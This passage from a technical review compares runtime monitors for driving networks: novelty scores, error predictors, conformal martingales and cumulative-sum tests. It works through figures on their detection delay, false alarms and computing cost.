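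| Unfamiliar, wrong | A detector trained in clear air misses a pedestrian in fog | Alarm | Alarm if the networks disagree | Unpredictable |

The missed lane change is a real example from *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023). It happened in dry Moscow traffic, the kind of traffic the forecaster was trained on.

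How often each case occurs depends on the road. In the foggy-coast example, the classifier was right on 95% of clear images and 70% of foggy ones. Suppose a novelty monitor flags exactly the foggy images. On the coast, 40% of images are foggy, so 12% of all images are foggy and wrong, and 3% are clear and wrong. The monitor therefore catches 80% of the errors. In the original test set, where 1% of images are foggy, it catches about 6%. In both places, 70% of its alarms are false, because the classifier is right on 70% of foggy images.

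A network's output for an unfamiliar input can also be partly right. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, tested a lane-mapping network that found nearly all lanes in familiar simulated towns. In unfamiliar towns, 72% of the lanes it drew were real, but it found only 52% of the real lanes.

In a driving system, one network's output can be right while the next one's is wrong. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that when DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, crashed in staged dangerous encounters, it had detected the other road user beforehand in 95.9% of cases. A monitor that checked only those detections would have found little wrong. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue for judging how an unusual input affects the whole robot's decisions,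 not just one model's accuracy.

### Errors that a perfect novelty monitor misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's job is to reject wrong predictions and that detecting OOD inputs is only a substitute for it. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the correct one. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining on the same data can change it.

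Part of their argument is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when they raised the brightness by factors of 2, 3 and 4. Any cut-off between normal and OOD brightness would be arbitrary, whereas each classification is either right or wrong. Right and wrong are less clear-cut in driving, where engineers have to choose how far off a box or a path may be before it counts as wrong.

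They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of every image in 27 shifted datasets. When the shifted images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made errors on normal images. Under covariate shift, it missed a larger share, and the network had classified many of the rejected images correctly. These tests mixed normal images with large numbers of shifted ones. On a road where nearly everything is familiar, a perfect detector would miss a far larger share of the errors, as in the 1% fog example.

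They advise leaving images that the network misclassifies out of the data that define "normal" for a monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Removing such images let a simple monitor catch 77% of errors instead of 75%, with no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution.

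As Guérin and colleagues note, the argument is about how to evaluate a monitor. It doesn't rule out building one from a novelty score, which may be the best option when engineers have no examples of errors in the new conditions.

Conversely, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network's uncertainty does not show whether an input is OOD. Their classifiers were uncertain about familiar photographs of several objects, because more than one label was correct. Using uncertainty to tell these photographs from ones of new kinds of object gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network's features can also fail to show that an input is OOD. A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and a distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54.

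Even a perfect model of the training data can detect shift less well than a simpler score. Suppose the brightness of training images follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and glare moves the mean to 2. A perfect density score flags very dark images as readily as very bright ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking the images by brightness alone gives 0.92, but the engineer would have to know in advance that the shift makes images brighter.

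Li and colleagues also point out that a network's outputs are a poor signal of fog, because engineers want them to stay the same under mild covariate shift. This is not a problem for someone who wants to detect errors.

### Monitoring conditions, data and the model separately

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) proposes using three monitors. The first checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, usually with fixed rules and other sensors. The second compares the input with the training data without using the network. The third looks for signs of error in the network's internal features or outputs. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are monitors of the third kind, although many papers describe them as out-of-distribution detectors.

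The test case is aircraft landing, in which a small detector has to find the runway in a camera image. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, and the data monitor checked four image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges. The model monitor checked whether the detector's internal values lay within the range they had for correct detections. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. These percentages follow from the published results:

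| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejected images with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Data | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Model | 10.6% | 38% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 48% |

In Dario and colleagues' test, predictions were barely more likely to be wrong on unusual images than on ordinary ones. About 20% of images rejected at random would have had an error, and the rate was hardly higher among those rejected by the monitors for design conditions and data. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since together they caught about half of the errors. The link between unfamiliar images and errors was clearer on Indian streets, where Keser and colleagues improved segmentation by less than 6 points by keeping only the most familiar images.

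The data monitor was more useful on images with artificial damage, but how much it helped depended on the kind of damage. In heavy fog, it rejected 95% of the images, but the detector had been right on 70% of those. With heavy noise, it rejected every image, and the detector had been wrong on 82% of them.

Under heavy noise, the model monitor rejected only 6% of the images with an error, but 46% of the images without one. This is probably because it checks only the boxes the detector produces, so it has nothing to check if noise makes the detector miss the runway. Landing images vary much less than street scenes, so these percentages may not apply to cars.

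*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" differently, to mean that the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. By this definition, an input can be out of scope even if the prediction happens to be right.

### What unlabelled images can reveal about errors

A car on the road collects images without labels. Theory limits what anyone can infer from them about the network's error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound for classifiers with two classes. Leaving out a term for the limited number of images, it is

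ε_road ≤ ε_train + ½ · d + λ.

Here ε_train and ε_road are the classifier's error rates on the training distribution and on the road. For any two classifiers of the chosen type, the rate at which they disagree may differ between the training distribution and the road, and ½ · d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

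Suppose the error rate in clear air is 5%. The pair with the largest difference disagrees on 4% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, so ½ · d is 26%. If λ is 3%, the error rate in fog is at most 34%. The actual rate could be 30%, as in the foggy-coast example, or 6% if fog barely affects the network's accuracy.

Engineers can estimate the distance d from unlabelled images, but estimating λ requires labelled images from the road. The distance is large when a classifier can easily tell the two sets of images apart. A novelty monitor that detects fog perfectly therefore shows only that the error rate could be high. For a large neural network, the bound is nearly useless because it allows any error rate up to 100%. This happens because some pairs of such networks agree on clear images and disagree on almost all foggy ones.

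A small distance between the training inputs and the inputs on the road doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example of 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the training inputs, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the inputs on the road, all labeled 1. The covariate shift assumption holds because no point has two different labels. The distance between the two sets is also small, since the shares of each set that fall in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Yet a classifier that always outputs 0 is right on every training input and wrong on every input on the road.

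Learning works on real images because similar images usually have the same label. The definition of covariate shift doesn't include this assumption, and the assumption fails in cases such as black ice that looks almost exactly like wet asphalt.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the road without assumptions that fix p(y|x), even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the inputs the classifier receives there.

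For example, suppose every image shows either a grey smear or a plainly empty pavement. In training, 40% of images show a smear, and half of the smears are pedestrians. The network labels every smear "pedestrian", so its error rate is 20%. On the road, 55% of images show a smear. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Under covariate shift, half of the smears are still pedestrians, and the error rate rises to 27.5%.
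- Under label shift, pedestrians have become twice as common but look the same as before. They now make up 40 of every 55 smears, and the error rate falls to 15%.

The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so no monitor could use them to determine whether the network had become more or less reliable.

If engineers can assume strict covariate shift, where p(y|x) stays the same, and every input on the road is also possible in training, importance weighting gives the correct error rate. The same assumptions would justify using an error predictor. Whether a fixed network is wrong depends only on the input and the correct answer, so the chance of an error on a given input also stays the same. This justification doesn't apply to fog that the error predictor's training data never included.

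Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating the error rate on new images. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images below it equals the network's known error rate on those images. The share of new images below that threshold is then the estimated error rate on the road. If 5% of clear validation images and 22% of foggy images fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate in fog is 22%. Across many kinds of shift, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They depend on confidence falling as errors increase. They also apply to a collection of images, so they would help a fleet operator more than a car that has to assess a single frame.

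### An audit of two driving networks

Advani and colleagues compared novelty scores with error predictors on the same frames, using the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet and the planner VAD. They computed novelty by fitting a Gaussian mixture to each network's camera features or to its bird's-eye-view features, which represent the scene from above. LaneSegNet failed if its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. VAD failed if its path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit someone the human had avoided. These are the AUROC values for predicting failure:

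| Monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of camera features | 0.679 | 0.500 |
| Novelty of bird's-eye-view features | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| Error predictor, internal features | 0.780 | 0.844 |
| Error predictor, no internal features | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Error predictor, all of these inputs | 0.811 | 0.890 |

Without internal features, the LaneSegNet monitor received only the predicted lanes, and the VAD monitor received only the path, motion and command. Novelty was moderately useful for detecting lane errors, but for VAD it was at best barely better than guessing. The error predictors worked on both networks and did best without internal features. When distance from the human's path was the only criterion for VAD, adding internal features lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.917.

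Under the original VAD criterion, a monitor given only the path and command scored 0.815, and one given only the car's motion and command scored 0.753. Both scored below the 0.844 reached with internal features, so a comparison with either one alone would have suggested that a monitor needs access to the planner's internals.

For LaneSegNet, adding internal features to the outputs changed the AUROC by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Over five training runs, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). A small gain is possible, but there is no clear evidence of one.

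The VAD comparison could be circular, because the planned path is both an input to the monitor and part of the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues checked this with two labels that depend on information the monitor did not receive, one for touching a road boundary and one for passing within a metre of another road user. On both labels, the monitor without internal features did about as well as, or better than, the one with only internal features. Adding internal features lowered the AUROC for boundary contact from 0.818 to 0.802. Circularity therefore can't fully explain why internal features added so little, although it may have inflated the 0.924.

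All the frames came from the datasets' ordinary validation sets, with no deliberate change of city or weather, so most of them probably resembled the training data. The audit shows that novelty predicts VAD's errors poorly in mostly familiar traffic, but it doesn't show how well any of these monitors would perform under shift.

### Predicting errors in new cities

Wiederer and colleagues tested their two monitors, a Gaussian mixture and an error predictor, under shift, using *Shifts* traffic from new cities and bad weather. Together the monitors added only 0.14 milliseconds of computation.

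The table shows how well each score detected shifted scenes and how well it ranked forecasts by error. A smaller error-retention area means a better ranking.

| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Error-retention area |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Error predictor | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Forecaster's own predicted spread | 0.503 | 0.244 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| Perfect ranking | 1.000 | 0.190 |

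Wiederer and colleagues conclude that a car needs both the Gaussian mixture to detect new kinds of scene and the error predictor to find bad forecasts. However, an AUROC of 0.568 is too low for a useful detector of new scenes. The shift raised the average forecasting error only from 1.03 to 1.23 metres, so many of the shifted scenes were probably no harder to forecast than familiar ones.

They also report the retention areas separately for familiar and shifted scenes, which shows whether the ranking got worse under shift. The error predictor's area was 0.222 in familiar scenes and 0.272 in shifted ones. Random ranking would give an area of half the average error, or about 0.52 in familiar scenes and 0.62 in shifted ones. The predictor's area was about 43% of the random value in familiar scenes and 44% in shifted ones, so it ranked errors almost equally well in both.

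This is encouraging for error prediction under covariate shift. However, the forecaster receives tracked positions, so the test does not cover road users that fog hides from the perception network. The error predictor, a separate monitor trained on past mistakes, ranked errors only slightly better than the forecaster's own predicted spread did.

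## Can the alarm come in time without too many false alarms?

A threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, as in the FPR95 figures, flags a normal frame every two seconds in a car that checks ten frames a second. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is shifted and the monitor catches 95% of those. Among 100,000 frames, it flags 95 of the 100 shifted ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true.

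A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Suppose the monitor's score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in clear air, and fog raises the mean to 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. For one false alarm an hour, only one normal frame in 36,000 may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to be 4.03. A foggy frame exceeds that value with a probability of 0.12%. On average, the car would drive through fog for about 820 frames, or 82 seconds, before the alarm went off, covering almost 2.5 kilometres at 30 metres a second.

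Fog usually lasts much longer than one frame, however, so a monitor can add up weak evidence from many frames.

### Averages and two-sample tests

The simplest way to combine frames is to average their scores, as SelfOracle does. In the example, the average of 25 independent frames has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.8 is four standard deviations above the normal mean. This is almost as strict as a threshold of 4.03 for a single frame. When fog begins, the average climbs as foggy frames replace clear ones, and it typically passes 0.8 after 20 frames, or two seconds. A shorter window reacts faster to dense fog but is worse at detecting faint haze.

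An average can miss a shift that makes some scores higher and others lower. A two-sample test compares the whole distribution of recent scores with a reference set from normal driving. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy D, where

D² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y).

X and X′ are randomly drawn recent scores, Y and Y′ are randomly drawn reference scores, E is the average, and k measures how close two scores are, for example k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). If every reference score were 0 and every recent score were 3, k would average 1 within each set and 0.011 between the sets, so D² would be 1.98. If the two sets had the same distribution, D² would be 0.

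A test with a 1% false alarm rate, repeated on a new window every 2.5 seconds, raises about 14 false alarms an hour. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out that most two-sample tests are meant for data collected beforehand. They see no obvious way to run such tests continuously without losing the limit on false alarms or using the data inefficiently.

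### Conformal p-values and martingales

Conformal methods replace the score with its rank, so the engineer does not need to know how normal scores are distributed. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) set aside calibration images that were not used to train the monitor. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 30 of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.03.

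If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, p falls below 0.05 only about 5% of the time. This holds for any novelty score, even a random number, so it limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects fog. But 5% is the rate that produced a false alarm every two seconds, and Cai and Koutsoukos warn that using single p-values makes a detector oversensitive.

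They therefore combine the p-values in a martingale, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its value M starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1. The probability that M ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the drive. Three frames in a row with p = 0.01 would raise M from 1 to 125.

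But M usually shrinks during normal driving. With ε = 0.5, its logarithm falls by an average of 0.19 per frame, so after 1,000 normal frames M is around e⁻¹⁹³. If fog then arrives, M has to recover the whole loss before the alarm can go off. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) limits this problem with a betting scheme that splits the money among a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet. The scheme repeatedly redistributes a small share equally, so that a losing bet never runs out of money. On a dataset of wine measurements, its martingales rose sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. Luo and colleagues report that such martingales generally do much worse on complex data such as images.

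In a test by Cai and Koutsoukos in the CARLA simulator, a car's braking system used a network to estimate the distance to an obstacle from camera images. Rain made the estimates wrong enough to cause a collision. Their monitor detected the rain in under a second, with very few false alarms. For each frame, it generates several similar images with a variational autoencoder and calculates a p-value for each image. This speeds up detection, but a single odd frame can count several times toward an alarm.

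*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library, recommends martingales for detecting when conditions change and ordinary p-values for finding individual odd observations.

### The cumulative-sum test

Another remedy is to reset M to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 1% limit for the whole drive then no longer holds, so the engineer chooses an average time between false alarms instead. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does the same with logarithms. Let f(s) be the density of the score s in normal driving and g(s) its density under the shift.

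1. Set the sum S to 0 and choose a threshold b.
2. For each new frame, calculate ℓ = ln(g(s)/f(s)), which is positive if the score is more typical of the shift.
3. Replace S with S + ℓ, or with 0 if S + ℓ is negative.
4. If S is at least b, raise the alarm and start again from 0. Otherwise, continue with the next frame.

In the fog example, ℓ is s − 0.5. Scores of −0.3, 0.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1 give sums of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.7.

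Under the shift, S grows by an average of D nats per frame, where D is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much information each frame provides. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite the classic result that a threshold of b = ln T keeps the average time between false alarms at T frames or more. The delay is then approximately

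ln T / D,

and no other test has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same rate of false alarms.

In the example, D is 0.5 nats. One false alarm an hour means T = 36,000, whose logarithm is 10.5, and dividing by D gives a delay of about 21 frames. The car travels 63 metres in that time, compared with almost 2.5 kilometres for the single-frame threshold. Allowing only one false alarm in ten hours adds less than five frames, or 14 metres. A weaker signal has a larger effect, because halving the information per frame doubles the delay.

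This lets us convert a single-frame AUROC into a distance. The table assumes one false alarm an hour, ten independent frames a second, a speed of 30 metres a second, and normally distributed scores whose spread does not change under the shift.

| AUROC on single frames | Information per frame (nats) | Delay (frames) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.03 | 337 | 1,010 |
| 0.71 | 0.31 | 34 | 103 |
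| 0.76 | 0.50 | 21 | 63 |
| 0.90 | 1.64 | 6 | 19 |

The two lowest values are roughly what Wiederer and colleagues' density monitor and De Vita and colleagues' gradient score achieved on real traffic in new cities and weather. An AUROC of 0.71 looks poor for a single decision but could be enough for a monitor that accumulates evidence.

The main objection to the cumulative-sum test is that engineers rarely know g, the distribution of scores in conditions nobody has recorded. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) describes the test's assumptions about the data before and after the change as very strong, and presents conformal martingales as a way to avoid them. Guo and colleagues instead assume that the shift raises every score by at least κ, and use f(s − κ) in place of g.

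It is safer to assume a small shift by choosing a small κ. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a true increase of 2.5, S grows by an average of 2 nats per frame when κ = 1. When κ = 5, the average growth is 0, so S does not rise steadily towards the threshold. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with real forecasting errors, where the test detected a shift of 2.5 with κ = 1 but failed to detect it with κ = 5 or 10.

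### Why video weakens the guarantee

Video frames are not exchangeable, because each one looks much like the one before. Suppose a car passes under a bridge, and the shade gives six frames in a row a p-value of 0.05. For independent frames, the probability of six values that low would be about one in 64 million. The martingale with ε = 0.5 is calculated as if the frames were independent, so it rises to 125 and sets off the alarm after 0.6 seconds, even though the car has met only one slightly unusual thing.

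Correlation also delays true alarms. If ten consecutive frames contain only as much information as one independent frame, an hour of driving provides the equivalent of 3,600 independent frames instead of 36,000. The cumulative-sum test then needs about 16 of these, which takes 16 seconds, so the car travels 490 metres before the alarm instead of 63.

An engineer can measure the false alarm rate on long recordings of normal driving instead of relying on the theorem. Three hours without a false alarm would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour, if false alarms occur independently. But the result applies only to the kinds of road in the recordings.

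Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a whole run, such as an aircraft's taxi to the runway, as one data point. A small network receives an earlier run and a new one in random order and predicts which is newer. Without a shift, it is right half the time, however good it is. Each correct prediction multiplies the martingale by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so it takes at least 13 runs to reach 100. The method detected gradual changes up to 11 times faster than an earlier method. It suits a fleet operator who wants to know whether conditions are drifting, but they say it is not meant to trigger a safety response to a sudden event within a run. They argue that one sample can hardly distinguish a shift from a rare event under normal conditions, but a car may have to brake in both cases.

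### Monitoring a forecaster's errors

Tongfei Guo and Lili Su of Northeastern University apply the cumulative-sum test to the errors of trajectory forecasts. The score is the distance between the path the network predicted for a neighbouring vehicle and the path the vehicle then took. Unlike a novelty score, it stays low in unfamiliar traffic that the network forecasts correctly.

The wait is a serious drawback. In the 2024 study by Guo and colleagues, forecasts covered three seconds (six steps) in ApolloScape, a dataset of Beijing traffic, and six seconds (twelve steps) in nuScenes. The car has to wait that long to calculate a forecast's full error. De Vita and colleagues designed *Forecasting the Past* to avoid this wait.

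Guo and colleagues created the shift by changing one of a vehicle's past positions in a way that looked plausible but raised the average forecasting error by 35% to 165%, depending on the network and dataset. With all methods set to the same average time between false alarms, the cumulative-sum test took 3 steps to detect the shift on ApolloScape when given both full error distributions, and 8 when given only their means and variances. Comparing each error with a moving average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50. The information per step is uncertain, because one of the paper's tables gives 0.20 nats and another gives 1.01 for the same network and dataset.

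A forecaster's errors also change in normal traffic, since a motorway is easier to predict than a busy junction. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that normal errors fall into a low group and a high group, with 6% to 42% in the high group. Their method assigns each error to the more likely group and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each group. In simulated sequences where the groups alternated as in real traffic, it cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps, with a false alarm about every 2,200 steps.

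In another of Guo and Su's tests, the delay was 8.2 steps when the method was given the shifted distribution and 12.4 when it was not. The false alarm rate was about 0.035, which by their definition means about one false alarm every 29 steps, or every 14 seconds at two steps a second.

Their newest monitor, described in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), also models how the errors evolve. It represents normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which traffic switches at random between an easy and a hard state. The monitor cannot observe these states directly, but each has its own distribution of errors. The monitor examines pairs of consecutive errors, so a change in how often traffic switches can show up even if the average error stays the same. For example, the sequences low, low, high, high and low, high, low,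 high contain the same errors, but only the first has two low errors in a row.

The monitor divides the errors into blocks of m = 50 steps and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between each block's pairs and those from normal driving. It subtracts an offset ζ, adds the result to a running sum that cannot fall below 0, and raises the alarm when the sum exceeds b. The theorems state that the worst-case average delay is at most

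mb / (√d − √a)² + m√d / (√d − √a),

and that the average time between false alarms is at least m · e^(qb). Here d is the amount by which the shift's discrepancy exceeds ζ, a is a noise term that shrinks with longer blocks, and q is a positive constant. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, as in the ordinary cumulative-sum test.

This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

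- Normal errors follow the two-state model, and the errors after the shift follow another model of the same kind.
- The shift changes the distribution of pairs by more than ζ, and by enough to exceed the noise.
- The reference distribution of normal pairs is exact. In practice, Guo and Su estimate it from the forecaster's training data, where errors tend to be smaller.
- The engineer chooses ζ properly. Guo and Su set it to the average discrepancy of normal blocks and write that this makes the sum drift downwards. If ζ equals that average, the sum has no drift before the limit at 0 applies, and the time between false alarms grows roughly with b² instead of exponentially.

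The measured delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for the 2025 method. At two steps a second, 17.5 steps is almost nine seconds, on top of the wait for each forecast's error. Guo and Su give the average time between false alarms as "≈ 2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in their previous paper, there is one false alarm every 100 steps, or every 50 seconds, which is much too often for a car.

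The measured delay is also hard to match to the theorem, whose general bound always exceeds one block of 50 steps. A note in the paper mentions a sliding window, which would explain the faster alarms. But the theorem covers separate blocks, so the guarantee may not apply to the version that Guo and Su tested.

The new monitor separated shifted from normal traffic better than the older ones. Its AUROC was 0.93 on motorways and 0.84 in dense Beijing traffic, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for the 2025 method. The shifts were again artificial. They moved vehicles by half a metre on average and raised forecasting error by 148%, whereas real changes of city and weather in *Shifts* raised it by only about 20 to 26%. Smaller increases give the monitor less information per step, so it would probably take longer to detect a shift on the road.

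### Warning times in simulators

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) measured how early uncertainty rises before a crash. They trained a network to steer from camera images in the Udacity simulator, where a car drives alone around a track at about 15 miles an hour. The network chose among 200 steering angles and ran 128 times per image with dropout. They added no bad weather, so the crashes came from the network's ordinary mistakes.

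Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the runs, gave the best warning. In the first five crashes, it crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds beforehand. At a threshold chosen for warnings three seconds ahead, it flagged 73% of crashes and 28% of normal moments. An early crossing is weak evidence with so many false alarms, because seven independent normal moments would include at least one above the threshold 90% of the time.

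In a follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues used the warning to control the car. They sampled many versions of a steering network and calculated the share whose steering was close to the chosen angle. If that share fell below 70%, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over. High mutual information also slowed the car.

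The test placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, every run was safe and the car never stopped needlessly. Each probability has a margin of 0.05, for which Michelmore and colleagues' formula requires 738 simulated runs at 95% confidence. But the guarantee covers only this obstacle on this road, and they described setting the thresholds after observing how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle.

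Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Andrea Stocco ran a broader comparison in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They compared ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions the steering network attends to. They used recordings from more than 70 Udacity simulations with 265 failures, in which the car left the track. One group of simulations had severe conditions, including night combined with rain, snow or fog, and another had milder rain, snow or fog. The third had sunny weather but deliberate faults in the steering network.

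They divided each drive into windows and took the highest score in each. An alarm counted as correct if it came in the window one, two or three seconds before a failure. These are averages over the three groups, in per cent:

| Monitor | Failures caught at 1 / 2 / 3 s | Alarms that were correct at 1 / 2 / 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 97 / 84 | 81 / 81 / 71 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 98 / 88 | 81 / 81 / 77 |
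| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 99 / 84 | 100 / 100 / 89 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98 / 95 / 83 | 39 / 38 / 34 |
| SelfOracle | 94 / 79 / 64 | 67 / 60 / 53 |
| ThirdEye | 93 / 89 / 82 | 25 / 25 / 24 |

The ensembles clearly did best. Earlier work in the same simulator found that three seconds of warning is enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles an hour. With 50 networks, the ensembles caught most failures one and two seconds ahead without any false alarms. The paper's abstract states that this holds even with relatively few networks, but with 5 or 10 networks in severe weather, only about 42% of the alarms were correct.

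These percentages would be lower on a real road, where failures are much rarer than in the study, which had more than three per simulation. According to its description of the method, the study also counted false alarms on sunny laps, one for each group. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it snowed would then get a perfect score in snow, even if the car drove well through most of it. Elsewhere, the paper says it measured precision in the abnormal conditions, so it is unclear how many needless alarms the ensembles would raise in bad weather.

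The group with faulty networks is a better test of whether a monitor can do more than recognise weather, and the ensembles' alarms there were almost always correct. But the recordings came from earlier studies, so the networks in the ensemble were not the ones steering. Their disagreement probably showed that the car was in an unusual position on the track. That is useful, but it means the ensemble was more like a separate monitor than a measure of the driving network's uncertainty.

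The Udacity track also has no other traffic, so these results don't show whether an ensemble would warn before the car hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect. Simulated rain and fog lack many effects of real weather, such as dirt on the lens and reflections from wet asphalt. Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold for each monitor from its results on the test drives, which an engineer could not do for conditions the car has not yet driven in.

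### Computing cost

The published times show that small ensembles can be fast, at least when the networks themselves are small.

| Task | Monitor | Time per frame or step |
|---|---|---|
| Steering in Udacity | Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms |
| | Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms |
| | Dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 ms |
| | Dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 ms |
| | SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |
| Trajectory forecasting | Ensemble | 38.7 ms |
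| | Monte Carlo dropout | 29.4 ms |
| | Ordinary cumulative-sum test | 4.3 ms |
| | Guo and Su's 2025 method | 5.1 ms |

Grewal and colleagues measured the steering times on a desktop processor without using its graphics card. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. The ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.6 gigabytes for SelfOracle. That is surprisingly high for an autoencoder and may be due to the implementation. Each steering network took up only 4.7 megabytes and processed 80-by-160-pixel images. A modern end-to-end planner is far larger, so an ensemble of five of them would take much longer to run.

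Adding up the evidence takes very little computation in comparison, since a cumulative-sum test stores only one number and updates it once per frame. A car can also save computation by running an expensive monitor less often. If ten consecutive frames contain only as much information as one, checking a single frame each second gives about the same delay as checking all ten, with a tenth of the computation. But the monitor could then miss a sudden hazard for up to a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels 30 metres.

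## What a warning changes in a car on the road

A warning prevents a crash only if a person or the car's software responds in time. The car can alert its driver, slow down, move out of traffic and stop, or ask a remote operator for help. The requirements for the warning depend on the response, and false alarms do more harm with some responses than with others.

| Response | What the warning has to provide | Main cost of a false alarm |
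|---|---|---|
| Alert the driver | Several seconds before the driver has to act | The driver learns to ignore alerts |
| Slow down | An estimate of how far ahead the car can still detect objects | Delay, and a rear-end crash if the braking is sudden |
| Change lane or stop | Enough notice to find a safe place while perception still works | A stationary car in traffic |
| Ask a remote operator | Time for a person to understand the scene | The operator's time |

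A mild response needs less evidence than a drastic one. Let p be the probability that the network is failing, H the harm a response prevents if the network is failing, and C the harm the response causes if it isn't. Responding is worthwhile if p · H exceeds (1 − p) · C, or equivalently if p exceeds C/(C + H). Suppose H is 99 for both slowing and stopping, while C is 1 for slowing and 33 for stopping on a motorway. The car should then slow down once p exceeds 1%, but stop only once p exceeds 25%. Engineers must convert a raw novelty score into a probability of failure before they can apply these thresholds.

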